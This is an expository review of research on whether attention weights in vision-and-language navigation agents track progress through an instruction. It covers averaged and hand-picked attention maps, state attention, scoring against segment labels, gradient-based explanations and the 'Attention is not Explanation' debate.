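A map of one route avoids the problems of averaging. *The Road to Know-Where* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2021) includes such a map for an agent that combines BERT with a recurrent network. On this R2R route, attention was on "exit the room" while the agent went to the door, and then on "turn left" as it turned. Attention later moved to "proceed through the room", and was on the end of the instruction when the agent reached a bathroom and stopped. Qi and colleagues describe the shift as intuitive. They also trained their agent to estimate its progress, but the estimate did not take the attention weights as a direct input, so this training probably influenced the weights less than it did in the self-monitoring agent.

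Ma and colleagues also describe several individual routes. On one, attention stayed on "walk up" while the agent climbed some stairs, then began to shift to "turn right" before the agent reached the top. On another, attention ended on the instruction's final full stop, which they interpret as the agent believing that it had finished. A full stop does not state a sub-goal, but its vector can contain information from the words before it.

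When Ma and colleagues judge these maps, they accept attention to a part of the instruction that the agent has completed, is carrying out or will need next. They have good reason to be lenient, because it is often unclear when one sub-goal ends and another begins, and they point out that "go towards the table" has no obvious moment of completion. But this standard is easy to meet when an instruction has only a few segments.

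An observer might accept a step in an attention map if the largest weight falls on the current segment of the instruction or an adjacent one. If the instruction had four segments that each took the same number of steps, and the largest weight fell on a segment at random, the observer would accept half the steps during the first and last segments and three quarters during the middle two, on average. The observer would therefore accept 62.5 per cent of the steps in a map that contained no information about the agent's progress.

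On one failed route, the agent's attention was on "take a left" and "go down", which Ma and colleagues consider correct, but the agent did not follow these directions. When it eventually stopped, the progress monitor's estimate was that 16 per cent of the instruction was complete. Giving these words the most weight was evidently not enough to produce the right move, so an attention map is limited evidence without a record of the agent's behaviour.

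The cause of the agent's actions is also unclear on successful routes. An agent that turns right while attending to "turn right" may be turning because the images show only one way to go, and Ma and colleagues report no intervention that would rule this out.

### Maps that differ by layer

Qi and colleagues had many attention maps to choose from. Their agent is a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads each, and at every step it processes the instruction separately with each direction it could move in. Each of these passes produces 144 sets of weights from any one position in the input.

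Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Ground Slow, Move Fast*, compared attention at different layers of their navigator, DualVLN. DualVLN uses a large vision-language model to mark its next waypoint in the camera image, and a smaller, faster model to plan the movement towards it. Its success rate in unfamiliar buildings on R2R-CE was 64.3 per cent.

When the large model was predicting a waypoint, its shallower layers attended mainly to objects, scene layout and direction cues in both the text and the images. Deeper layers increasingly focused on the part of the image containing the waypoint, and the deepest layers attended heavily to the word STOP. Wei and colleagues interpret this sequence as a gradual refinement from general context to a precise location, followed by a decision about whether the task is complete.

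The model is prompted to output STOP when it has finished, so the word is present at every step and is not part of the route. Someone who saw only the deepest layers might conclude that the agent was about to stop, while someone who saw the shallower ones might conclude that it was looking for a landmark. Wei and colleagues do not claim that attention at any layer follows the order of the instruction. If another researcher found such a pattern at one layer of a similar model, readers would need to know how many layers the researcher had examined before finding it.

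### Hand-picked and random examples

Researchers rarely explain how they selected the maps of single routes that they publish. Suhr and Artzi (2018), in *Situated Mapping of Sequential Instructions to Actions with Single-step Reward Observation*, are an exception. Their agent carried out sequences of five instructions in three simple simulated settings, where it poured coloured chemicals between beakers, moved people and their hats, or rearranged a row of shapes. It had separate attention mechanisms for the current instruction, the previous instructions and the state of the simulated world.

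They first show an example they say they picked by hand. The instruction was "It turns completely brown", and the agent had to work out from the previous instructions which beaker "it" meant. Its attention was mostly on the words "brown one" in those instructions, which referred to the right beaker, and on that same beaker in the simulated world. The agent correctly removed three units of liquid and replaced them with three brown ones.

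Suhr and Artzi report that, in randomly selected examples, the attention did not always match intuitions about where it should be. They include one random example from each of the three settings, and the agent acted correctly in all of them. The agent was also fairly good at interpreting references such as "it", getting 92.3 per cent right in the chemistry setting, 88.7 per cent with the people and 76.0 per cent with the shapes. So an unintuitive map need not mean that an agent has misunderstood its instruction.

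The agent received its instructions one at a time, so it did not have to work out which one to follow. The finding therefore concerns whether attention falls on sensible words and objects, not whether it moves through a long instruction in order. Suhr and Artzi also do not report how often the random examples looked wrong.

Their warning about selection applies to navigation as well. Suppose only one in five of an agent's attention maps looks orderly. A researcher who looks through ten of them has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one orderly map, and can publish it without being dishonest. Showing a few maps chosen at random is better but still not enough, because if half of an agent's maps look orderly, three random ones will all look orderly one time in eight.

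### Commands with a known order

Intuition matters less when a task has fixed rules. In *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019) used SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands that each have one correct sequence of actions. Commands joined by "and" are carried out in the order they are written, but "after" reverses that order. "Jump left after walk twice" means walk, walk, turn left and jump. Attention that followed the order of execution would start near the end of this command and later move back to the beginning, so it would be easy to distinguish from attention that followed the text order.

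Some SCAN commands should not produce a diagonal in either direction. "Jump around left" means turning left and then jumping, four times over. The attention would have to switch back and forth between "left" and "jump", so a researcher who scored the map by its closeness to a diagonal would score it too low.

Russin and colleagues' model is also unusually well suited to this kind of reading. It gives each word a vector that contains no information about the other words, and chooses each action using only the weighted sum of these vectors. A separate recurrent network uses word order to set the attention weights, and affects the action only through them. The model therefore avoids the problems of mixing and memory that make attention hard to interpret in most navigating agents.

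Russin and colleagues showed the model the word "jump" only by itself during training, then tested it on longer commands containing the word. Its median accuracy over 25 training runs was 91.0 per cent. They plotted attention for a series of increasingly complex commands, pairing each new command with a similar one from the training data. The weights for the new commands differed slightly from those for the familiar ones but were usually good enough to produce the right actions. In the last example, the model attended to the wrong parts of the command and produced the wrong actions.

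One would expect that mistake from the design, since the weights determine which words can affect each action. In the self-monitoring agent's failed route, by contrast, attention was on the right words and the agent still went wrong. But Russin and colleagues chose their examples as illustrations and do not report how often attention matched the correct order.

Even this model leaves one ambiguity. If a command contains "walk" twice, both occurrences have the same vector, so attending to either one has the same effect on the next action. The attention map could therefore point to the wrong half of the command even when the model chooses the correct action.

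Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, used a related design for Atari games, where an agent attends to the screen and has no written instruction. A soft attention bottleneck limits what the agent receives from its view of the game. Mott and colleagues argue that this lets them directly observe what information the agent uses to select its actions. They found that the agent learned separate queries for what was on the screen and where it was, and that a few strategies recurred across games. The agent performed about as well as the leading agents of the time.

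A bottleneck is a better reason to trust an attention map than the map's appearance, because information that does not pass through the bottleneck cannot affect the action. If an instruction-following agent had a similar bottleneck for its text, its attention weights would help narrow down which words it could have used at a given step, but would not show which of those words changed its action.

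## A navigation study in which attention lost the order and skipped segments

The self-monitoring agent's near-diagonal attention map is an average over many runs. Zhang and colleagues found that on individual routes, the agent's attention moved forward through the instruction but skipped many segments. They also tried soft attention over whole segments, which did not follow the order of the instruction. Their own method, state attention, moved gradually from the first segment to the last.

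The first two results are evidence against reading soft attention as a record of sub-goals, but they come from a handful of examples. The third result follows from the formula for state attention, so it would hold even if the agent were lost.

### Splitting instructions into spatial configurations

Zhang and colleagues call their segments spatial configurations, the smallest units of language that describe where something is, or how it moves, relative to a landmark or a path. The instruction "Move to the table with chair, and stop" has two, "move to the table with chair" and "stop". In the first, "move" is the motion indicator, "to" is the spatial indicator and "table" is the landmark. The phrase "table with chair" also describes a spatial relation, but it involves no movement, so the software leaves it inside the larger configuration.

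The software divides the instruction into sentences, uses a grammatical parser to find the verb phrases, and splits each sentence so that a configuration generally has no more than one motion indicator. The agent represents each configuration as a single vector by taking a weighted average of the vectors for the configuration's words, then attaching separate vectors for the motion indicator and the main landmark. The word vectors come from an encoder that reads the whole instruction, so a configuration's vector can contain information from neighbouring configurations.

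### Three schemes and six maps

For each scheme, Zhang and colleagues show one example from a familiar building and one from an unfamiliar building:

| Scheme | What receives the weights | Pattern in the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Soft attention over configurations | Whole segments | Does not preserve the order |
| Self-monitoring agent | Individual words | Moves forward gradually but skips many segments |
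| State attention | Whole segments | Moves gradually from the first segment to the last |

They conclude that soft attention over configurations cannot preserve the "sequential execution order". But the maps show only the agent's attention at each step, not which sub-goal it was carrying out, so they are evidence about the text-order claim and provide little evidence about the execution-order claim. A skipped segment is one that received little attention, and the agent may still have carried it out.

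It is also unclear why attention shifted forward over words but not over configurations. The size of the units may matter, but Ma and colleagues also gave each word a position code and fed the attention weights to a progress monitor. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a position code for their configurations. Soft attention over configurations may have lost the order because it had less information about position or less training to track progress.

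### State attention can only move forward

Soft attention computes a new set of weights at every step. State attention instead updates the previous weights, starting with all the weight on the first segment. At each step $t$, a small network called the controller produces two probabilities, $s_t$ for staying and $a_t = 1 - s_t$ for advancing. Every segment keeps a share $s_t$ of its weight and passes a share $a_t$ to the next one:

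$$\alpha_{t,i} = s_t\,\alpha_{t-1,i} + a_t\,\alpha_{t-1,i-1}$$

Suppose an instruction has three segments and the controller gives 0.4 for staying and 0.6 for advancing at both of the first two updates. The weights start at [1, 0, 0]. After the first update, the first segment keeps 0.4 and the second receives 0.6, giving [0.4, 0.6, 0]. At the second update:

- The first segment keeps 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
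- The second keeps 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and receives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, for a total of 0.48.
- The third receives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The new weights are [0.16, 0.48, 0.36].

The controller bases its probabilities on the agent's previous state, the current images, and how well the landmarks in the attended segments match the objects in view. Zhang and colleagues have it learn from these inputs because a fixed rule would be hard to write. Seeing a table, for example, is not enough to tell whether the agent has completed "move to the table" or "move past the table".

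Let $m_t = \sum_i i\,\alpha_{t,i}$ be the average position of the attention. The published formula does not state what happens to weight that would move beyond the last segment, $K$. If it stays there, the average position changes as follows:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + a_t\,(1 - \alpha_{t-1,K})$$

The term in brackets is the weight that has not yet reached the last segment, and a share $a_t$ of it moves forward one place. Neither factor can be negative, so the average position never decreases. In the example, it goes from 1 to 1.6 and then to 2.2.

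The agent's surroundings affect only $a_t$, which sets how fast attention moves. If the agent walked in circles, its attention would still move from the first segment towards the last, or at worst stand still. A controller that ignored the images and always gave 0.5 would also produce an orderly map, even for an instruction with shuffled segments. Zhang and colleagues' orderly maps are therefore not evidence that the agent carried out its sub-goals in order. The timing of the shifts could be informative, since the controller has to learn it, but testing this would require a record of when the agent completed each segment.

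Under state attention, a segment may never have the largest weight. Suppose the controller assigns 0.3 to advancing at the first two updates and 1 at the third. The weights go from [1, 0, 0] to [0.7, 0.3, 0], then to [0.49, 0.42, 0.09], and then to [0, 0.49, 0.51]. The largest weight moves straight from the first segment to the third, so an observer who recorded only the largest weight would conclude that the agent had skipped the second.

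### Orderly attention and success rates

Keeping attention in order with state attention did not consistently improve the success rate. Zhang and colleagues compared their agent with the self-monitoring agent, using the same training procedure and no additional synthetic data. In familiar buildings, their agent had a success rate of 65 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the self-monitoring agent. In unfamiliar buildings, the rates were 39 per cent and 44 per cent. When the self-monitoring agent used the hard switch of Hong and colleagues, which shows the agent one segment at a time, it reached 42 per cent in unfamiliar buildings.

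The pattern was similar with a second training procedure, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The agent with state attention reached 59 per cent in familiar buildings and 44 per cent in unfamiliar ones, compared with 55 and 47 per cent for that procedure's baseline.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results in unfamiliar buildings mainly to object detection. Their agent matches landmarks in the text with objects that a separate program finds in the images, and this fails when the program misses an object. In one example, the agent correctly walked to a glass door but went wrong when told to go to some pottery. The program had not detected the pottery from the agent's starting view, and the word "pottery" did not appear in the training data.

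These comparisons can't isolate the effect of state attention, because the agents also differed in their word representations and their use of detected objects. Zhang and colleagues tested the contributions of motion indicators, landmarks and the landmark-matching score, but kept state attention in every version. They don't report a success rate for the agent that used soft attention over configurations, so we can't tell whether losing the order made it worse at navigating.

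Two of the same researchers later returned to soft attention in *Explicit Object Relation Alignment for Vision and Language Navigation* (Zhang and Kordjamshidi, 2022). Their new agent splits instructions in the same way but recomputes the weights on the configurations at every step. It reached 52 per cent in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 45 per cent for the best version of the agent with state attention, which had the advantage of synthetic training data. In familiar buildings it reached 60 per cent, compared with 65. The new agent also matched objects and spatial relations differently, which may account for the improvement. But the result shows that an agent can navigate fairly well without a mechanism that forces its attention to move forward.

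### How skipped segments can average to a diagonal

The skipped segments in Zhang and colleagues' examples are consistent with the diagonal that Ma and colleagues found, because an average can cover every segment in order even if each run skips one. The average also can't show which segments each run skipped. Suppose one run attends to segments 1, 1, 3 and 4, skipping segment 2, and another attends to 1, 2, 4 and 4, skipping segment 3. Their average would be the same as that of two runs that attended to 1, 2, 3 and 4 and to 1, 1, 4 and 4, where the first skips nothing and the second skips both middle segments.

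Averaging can hide a loss of order in the same way. If one run in ten attended to the segments in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 and the rest kept the correct order, the largest weights in the average would still lie on the diagonal. A researcher would have to count these problems in each run before averaging to know how common they are, and neither group reports such a count.

### What six examples can establish

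One clear example is enough to refute the idea that soft attention always preserves the order of an instruction. Zhang and colleagues provide two, one for each type of building, but these don't establish how often attention loses the order. If they had chosen the two maps at random, finding both out of order would suggest a true rate above about 22 per cent, because at that rate both would be out of order only about 5 per cent of the time. They do not explain how they chose the maps, so the true rate may be lower.

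They also report no intervention. If attention skips "turn right", deleting those words from the instruction would help show whether the agent was using them anyway, perhaps from memory.

The maps for the self-monitoring agent also show the weight of each word, with lines marking where the configurations begin and end, so a reader has to add up the weights in each segment by eye. Suppose one segment has seven words with weights of 0.06, and another has one word with a weight of 0.30 and five with 0.01. The second segment contains the only conspicuous word, but its total is 0.35, compared with 0.42 for the first. A segment could therefore look skipped even though it received more attention than any other.

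### Innocent reasons for skipping a segment

Even when a segment receives little attention, the agent has not necessarily made a mistake, because R2R routes are short compared with the number of segments. Zhang and colleagues labelled 845 configurations by hand in 200 instructions, about 4.2 per instruction. A path has four to six moves plus the decision to stop, so there is little more than one decision per configuration. If an instruction had seven configurations and its path had only four moves, the agent would make five decisions, and at least two configurations could not have the largest weight at any step.

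Some segments require no move. In the annotations of Hong and colleagues, about 15 per cent of segments cover only one viewpoint, with commands such as "rotate slightly to the left" or "wait by the sink". The agents in this comparison choose a direction and jump to the next viewpoint in a single action, so a small rotation has no step of its own, but an agent can carry out a command to wait by deciding to stop.

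Researchers often merge such segments with their neighbours when they prepare training data. Hong and colleagues usually combined them with the next segment. In *Learning and Verifying Progress*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged trailing segments that required no action into the previous segment for a dataset of longer routes. Zhang and colleagues counted configurations by their verbs, so an agent that attended to the merged segments could appear to skip some of those configurations.

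Segments also differ in length. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress*, criticise distance to the goal as a measure of progress because segments can cover unequal distances. For the same reason, an even diagonal is a poor standard for attention. If "go down the long hall" takes four moves and the next two segments take one move in total, attention should stay on that phrase for most of the route and then advance quickly.

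A single move can complete two segments, as in Zhang and colleagues' example "turn right, and walk past the couch". Their agent tended to choose any viewpoint to the right without the landmark-matching score, but with the score it took both segments into account and chose the viewpoint from which it could see the couch. Soft attention might put most of its weight on "walk past the couch" at this step because that segment is more specific, and the agent would still turn right. Similarly, Ma and colleagues describe a successful route on which the self-monitoring agent began by attending to both "enter bedroom from balcony" and "turn left".

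Attending to a later segment can be useful too. Zhang and Kordjamshidi discuss the instruction "Walk past the kitchen towards the dining room. Stop before you reach the table." An agent that looked only for the kitchen might walk into it. Looking for the table, which appears in the second segment, makes the agent more likely to choose the right direction while it is still carrying out the first. Their agent worked best when it used the three highest-weighted landmarks at each step, and did worse with only one or with all of them. Planning ahead like this could look like a loss of order on an attention map.

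Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the parser, which extracted configurations with 85 per cent accuracy on the hand-labelled instructions. If its errors were independent, an instruction with four configurations would have a 48 per cent chance of containing at least one error, although errors probably cluster in difficult sentences. One type of error is treating a description as a separate step. For example, the parser splits "Turn left. There is a rocking chair in it" into two configurations, but the second gives the agent nothing to do, so attention could reasonably skip it.

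The parser also keeps configurations in text order when the agent should carry them out in reverse, as in "Stop once you pass the counter on the right". Soft attention that correctly began with the counter would look wrong on the map. State attention would begin with all its weight on "stop" and then move to the counter, so it would look orderly even though the order is wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many instructions have this problem.

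These explanations can account for an occasional skipped segment or jump ahead, but they seem less able to account for many skipped segments, unless the instruction is unusually long or the parser has split it badly. Out-of-order attention can also be harmful. Huang and colleagues describe how an agent still influenced by a completed "turn left" could turn left again. If attention returned to "turn left", the agent might be making this mistake, or it might be correctly using the earlier turn to work out where it is.

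Telling these cases apart requires a record of which moves belong to which segment. Hong and colleagues had released such a record for R2R in 2020, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare their attention maps with it.

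## Attention compared with step-by-step annotations

To score an attention map, researchers need labels that match each step of a route to a segment of the instruction. They have collected these labels from human annotators and, more recently, generated them with other models. Scoring lets researchers compare many routes without judging each plot by eye, but the scores depend on which attention weights they use and how they combine those weights.

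### Matching segments to steps

The main human labels for R2R are the segment annotations of Hong and colleagues (Fine-Grained R2R, or FGR2R). They split each instruction with a program that uses its grammatical structure. On 300 instructions that they also split by hand, the program's splits closely matched the manual ones, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical wording. Before marking the segments, annotators watched a run-through of the route and moved along it in an interactive window. Hong and colleagues tested 126 people on 15 reference samples each and kept the 58 who agreed well with the reference. Segments cover 2.4 viewpoints on average and seven at most.

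The FGR2R annotation form accepted an answer only if each segment began at the viewpoint where the previous one ended, so the labels always follow the order of the text. If an instruction mentions a later sub-goal first, attention that followed the correct order of execution would score badly against these labels. Neighbouring segments also share a viewpoint, and either label could be right there.

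Annotating continuous movement requires a label for every camera frame. *GuidedNav* (2026) introduces two datasets with such labels. For Guided-R2R, the researchers matched each viewpoint in FGR2R to the nearest recorded position on the continuous path and carried over the segment boundaries. Guided-RxR covers RxR, a dataset with longer routes and more detailed instructions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, split the English instructions into segments. The researchers then roughly matched the text to the path using RxR's records of when each word was spoken and where the human guide was. A second model, GLM-4.5V, refined the boundaries using the images. *GuidedNav* does not report how often these automatic labels agree with human ones.

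The system in *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) avoids the matching problem. It cuts a path into stretches, writes a short instruction for each, and joins these into a full instruction, so each segment of the instruction is already paired with its stretch of path.

All these labels describe the correct path, so they do not show which segment an agent is carrying out after it has taken a wrong turn.

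### The progress pointer and skipped segments

For four segments with attention shares $p_1$ to $p_4$, the progress pointer of Hou and colleagues is

$$\mu = 0\,p_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,p_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,p_3 + 1\,p_4$$

Shares of (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) give a pointer of 0.5. Shares of (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) also give 0.5, because one third and two thirds average to one half. The pointer therefore can't show whether attention fell on the middle segments, and this can remain true for a whole route:

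| Step | Attention to each segment in turn | Attention that skips the middle | Pointer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0, 0, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.33, 0, 0, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Hou and colleagues plot the shares together with the pointer for individual routes. A gap like this would show up in those plots but not in an average of the pointer over many routes. They also compare the pointer with the agent's distance to the goal and find that on failed routes the pointer tends to run ahead of the agent.

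Huang and colleagues use a pending score, which should fall as the agent completes a segment. For each word, they add up the attention from every part of the path so far, cap the total at 1 and subtract it from 1. They then average the scores within each segment. On the two routes they plot, each segment's score drops after the agent completes it. They also report that landmark information increased the difference between completed and pending segments from 0.0786 to 0.1101.

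The pending score declines partly by construction, because every move adds attention to the total. The useful information is which segment's score drops at which step, and Huang and colleagues do not check this against the FGR2R labels.

### Choices that change the score

Studies differ in which layers and heads they use. Hou and colleagues average all the heads in one layer, while *GuidedNav* uses only two heads in its model's 27th layer. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), which examines models that control robots from images and language, averages over heads and layers. Averaging many heads can hide an unusual one. Using only a few avoids this problem but may miss the heads that follow the segments most closely.

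Hou and colleagues add up the attention in each segment, so their method favours long segments. If an agent spread its attention evenly over every word, a ten-word segment would receive five times as much as a two-word one. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* divides the attention on each part of the text by its number of tokens. It also leaves out special tokens and the fixed wording of the prompt, which can attract attention for reasons unrelated to the task.

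Researchers also have to decide whether to average the heads before or after rescaling the weights to add up to one over the instruction. Suppose one head puts 0.36 of its attention on segment 1, 0.04 on segment 2 and the rest on the images. Another head puts 0.02 on segment 2 and the rest on the images. Hou and colleagues average the heads before rescaling, which would give segment 1 a share of 86 per cent. *GuidedNav* rescales each head separately and then averages, which would give segment 1 only 45 per cent and segment 2 the other 55. Rescaling first gives a head with very little attention on the instruction as much influence as any other.

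### Scores for an ordinary agent

*GuidedNav* uses two standard measures, AUROC and AUPRC, to test how well attention separates the words of the active segment, the part of the instruction the agent should be carrying out, from the other words. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen word from the active segment has a higher weight than a randomly chosen word from elsewhere in the instruction, so chance is 50 per cent. AUPRC is calculated by taking each word in the active segment and finding what share of the words with at least that much weight belong to the segment. AUPRC is the average of these shares, and its chance level is roughly the segment's share of all the words.

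The base agent in *GuidedNav* is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for images and text. It was trained on expert routes and on expert corrections to routes it had chosen itself, without any segment labels. On R2R-CE routes in unfamiliar buildings, its attention identified the active segment with an AUROC of 53.2 per cent and an AUPRC of 34.5 per cent. Instructions average 3.6 segments, so chance would give an AUPRC of about 28 per cent, or somewhat more because instructions with few segments raise the average. The agent's attention was therefore barely better than chance, yet it succeeded in 59.3 per cent of episodes.

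This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can navigate fairly well without attention that marks its current sub-goal, but it covers only two heads. *GuidedNav* does not explain that choice, and other heads in the base agent may have followed the segments better.

Both measures also depend only on how the words rank. Suppose the active segment has three words with weights of 0.60, 0.04 and 0.03, and the other four words have weights of 0.12, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05. The active segment has two thirds of the attention, but the AUROC is only 33 per cent because two of its three words rank below all four other words. The AUPRC is 59 per cent, against a chance level of 43. The active segment may therefore often have had the largest total despite the base agent's low AUROC. Reporting each segment's total would have shown whether it did.

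### Training attention on the labels

The researchers then trained the agent to attend to the active segment. If $S_t$ is the set of words in that segment at step $t$, and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention to word $i$, the added penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{subtask}} = -c_t \log \sum_{i \in S_t} \alpha_{t,i}$$

The sum is the segment's share of the attention to the instruction. With $c_t = 1$, a share of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39, a share of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a share of 1 gives zero. How the agent distributes attention within the segment doesn't affect the penalty.

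The factor $c_t$ stops long segments from dominating training. Suppose the data consisted of a hallway segment with 40 examples and a turn with 10. Each hallway example would have a factor of 0.625 and each turn example a factor of 2.5, so each segment would have a total weight of 25.

The full system adds two other kinds of training. One directs attention to landmarks in the current image, and the other teaches the agent about the three-dimensional layout of its surroundings. The base agent had the same amount of final training on the same routes, without these additions. The table below gives two more navigation scores, oracle success and SPL. Oracle success counts an episode if the agent came within three metres of the goal at any point, and SPL gives less credit for a success if the agent took a longer path than necessary. All figures are percentages.

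| Agent | AUROC | AUPRC | Success | Oracle success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 53.2 | 34.5 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 56.1 |
| Subtask guidance only | not reported | not reported | 62.9 | 72.3 | 55.2 |
| Full system | 76.1 | 56.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 59.1 |

The rise in AUROC and AUPRC shows that an agent can learn to mark the active segment and keep doing so in unfamiliar buildings. It is little evidence about agents without this training, since the researchers applied the penalty to the same two heads they later scored. The self-monitoring agent's diagonal map has a similar limitation. *GuidedNav* also doesn't report attention scores for subtask guidance alone, so it is unclear how much the other training contributed.

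Subtask guidance by itself raised the success rate by 3.6 points but slightly lowered SPL, meaning the agent's successful routes became less direct. The agent also came close to the goal much more often, but the share of episodes in which it came close and still failed rose from 4.5 to 9.4 per cent. Better attention to the current segment evidently did not solve the problem of when to stop. The full system improved on the base agent mainly on routes longer than 8.43 metres, which have more steps at which an agent can lose its place.

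The labels themselves may explain most of the improvement, so the extra successes don't show that attending to the right segment helped. The penalty changed parameters that the whole agent uses, and the labels also helped when the researchers didn't use them to train attention directly. They trained one version to write out the active segment as a separate task, and it reached 62.0 per cent. In a test of 1,839 episodes, each success rate has a sampling error of about 1.1 points, so the difference between 62.0 and 62.9 could easily be chance.

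The researchers warn that their attention maps show relative attention within the instruction or the image, and do not directly measure how much each word contributed to an action. They do not treat the maps as causal evidence.

### Explanations that barely change along a route

An explanation of an agent's actions should change when the agent moves on to a new sub-goal. In *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that existing visual explanations often don't change. These explanations are heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to an action. Heat maps produced by one method, TAM, had an average similarity of 96.8 per cent across different stages of a route. The importance TAM assigned to the words of the instruction also barely changed, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.02, where zero means the distributions are identical.

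Yao and colleagues developed a method that combines attention with gradients. Let $A(i,j)$ be the attention from word $i$ to image patch $j$ in one head, and $F$ the score the agent gave to the action it chose. The importance of that pair of word and patch is

$$M(i,j) = \sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\left[A_{l,h}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{l,h}(i,j)}\right]_+$$

The derivative measures how much the action's score would change if the attention weight increased slightly. A weight of 0.3 with a derivative of 0.1 contributes 0.03, while a weight of 0.1 with a derivative of 0.8 contributes 0.08. The brackets set negative products to zero, and $w_{l,h}$ gives more influence to heads that the action is more sensitive to. The sum covers all heads in layers 8 to 15.

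Yao and colleagues add up each word's importance over all the patches in an image to get a share for that word. They then use these shares to calculate an average position in the instruction, much like the progress pointer. They do this for the current image and for earlier ones. When they refine the current heat map, they give more weight to earlier images at a similar position. An earlier image at the same position gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that is half the instruction away. A final filter removes isolated spots.

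Their method lowered the similarity between stages to 57.4 per cent and raised the difference in word importance to 0.33. More change between stages is not always an improvement, since random explanations would also change a lot. The new maps were more concentrated, with 43.4 per cent of the importance in the top tenth of values, compared with 13.5 per cent for TAM. Diffuse maps tend to resemble each other, so some of the change may come from this greater concentration.

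To test whether the highlighted regions mattered, the researchers masked them and measured how much the log probability of the chosen action fell. They then subtracted the average fall from masking random regions, because any mask can disturb the agent. The following scores are for the agent NaVILA, multiplied by 100:

| Method | R2R | RxR |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 31.98 | 28.46 |
| GradCAM | 17.66 | 27.83 |
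| TAM | 14.92 | 23.32 |
| DEX-AR | 14.54 | 21.13 |

On R2R, masking the regions the new method selected left the action about 27 per cent less probable than masking random regions did. For GradCAM, an older method that also uses gradients, the figure was about 16 per cent. On RxR the two methods differed by only 0.63, which means little without error estimates.

The stage adjustment, which tracks the stage of the instruction, contributed little to these results. On R2R, the method scored 26.61 with neither the stage adjustment nor the final filter, 27.81 with only the stage adjustment, and 30.82 with only the filter. The test also masks images but leaves the instruction intact, so it doesn't show that the agent used the words the method marked as important.

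Yao and colleagues also measured whether the highlighted regions contained relevant objects, and their method scored 43.70 per cent on R2R, compared with 35.91 per cent for GradCAM. But they defined relevance by the whole instruction, so a heat map that highlighted a landmark from a completed segment could score well.

They suggest using the method to diagnose failures. On one route, the agent should have gone through a doorway on the right before crossing a hallway, but it turned left. Word importance had shifted to the later clause about the hallway. They interpret this as the agent moving on to the next sub-goal too early. This explanation is reasonable, and removing the hallway clause could test it.

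### What agreement with labels can prove

Close agreement between attention and segment labels would support the execution-order claim for the heads in question, but only if it were better than timing alone could achieve. One route in Guided-RxR has four segments that take 8, 41, 33 and 33 frames. Attention that ignored the images and spent a quarter of the route on each segment would be on the right one in 80 of the 115 frames, or 70 per cent. *GuidedNav* does not report a baseline of this kind. Routes with very uneven segments would make a better test, because this baseline would do badly on them.

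Poor agreement is also hard to interpret, since the agent may be looking ahead or keeping track of its progress in other heads.

Neither result settles the causal claim. The best evidence comes from landmarks in images, which researchers can label much as they label segments. In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested eight navigation models on 7,228 samples from R2R and RxR. Each sample has an instruction, a phrase that names one landmark, the outline of that landmark in the images, and a correct action. They measured the importance of each part of the image in three ways, using attention, gradients, and the product of the two. They counted a landmark as located if the area inside its outline had unusually high importance compared with the same outline moved elsewhere in the image.

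If the models relied on these landmarks, one might expect them to locate the landmark more often when they chose an acceptable action. Only two of 60 comparisons supported this. The direction of the difference could also depend on the measure. For the earlier images that the Uni-NaVid model saw, attention located the landmark 3.9 percentage points less often when the action was acceptable, while gradients located it 1.4 points more often.

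Sun and colleagues also edited the images, replacing either the landmark or a region of the same shape with a plain colour. They checked whether the landmark edit had a larger effect in the samples where the combined measure gave the landmark more importance. The correlations were all positive but weak, from 0.016 to 0.182, with a median of 0.047. An explanation can therefore match a human label well and still be a poor guide to what would change the agent's output. But the edits may have left the landmark's outline and surroundings visible. The models could then still have recognised some landmarks, which would weaken the correlation even if the explanations were accurate.

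## Tests that change attention in text models

Researchers change attention weights and see whether the model's output changes, to test whether the weights affect what the model does or only match a set of labels. They began with text classifiers, in a dispute that ran from 2019 to 2020, and have since moved on to large language models.

### The case against attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks on tasks such as deciding whether a film review was positive, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions about news articles. Each network had a bidirectional recurrent encoder, one attention layer and a classifier, and produced one set of attention weights and one decision for each text.

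They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in the word, and the effect of deleting the word. They used a rank correlation that is 1 if two measures put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Depending on the dataset and the predicted class, the average correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion.

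The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when the encoder handled each word separately. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the recurrent encoder, which mixes information from different words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary ranking could lower any rank correlation. But this noise should also have affected the correlation between gradients and deletion, which generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

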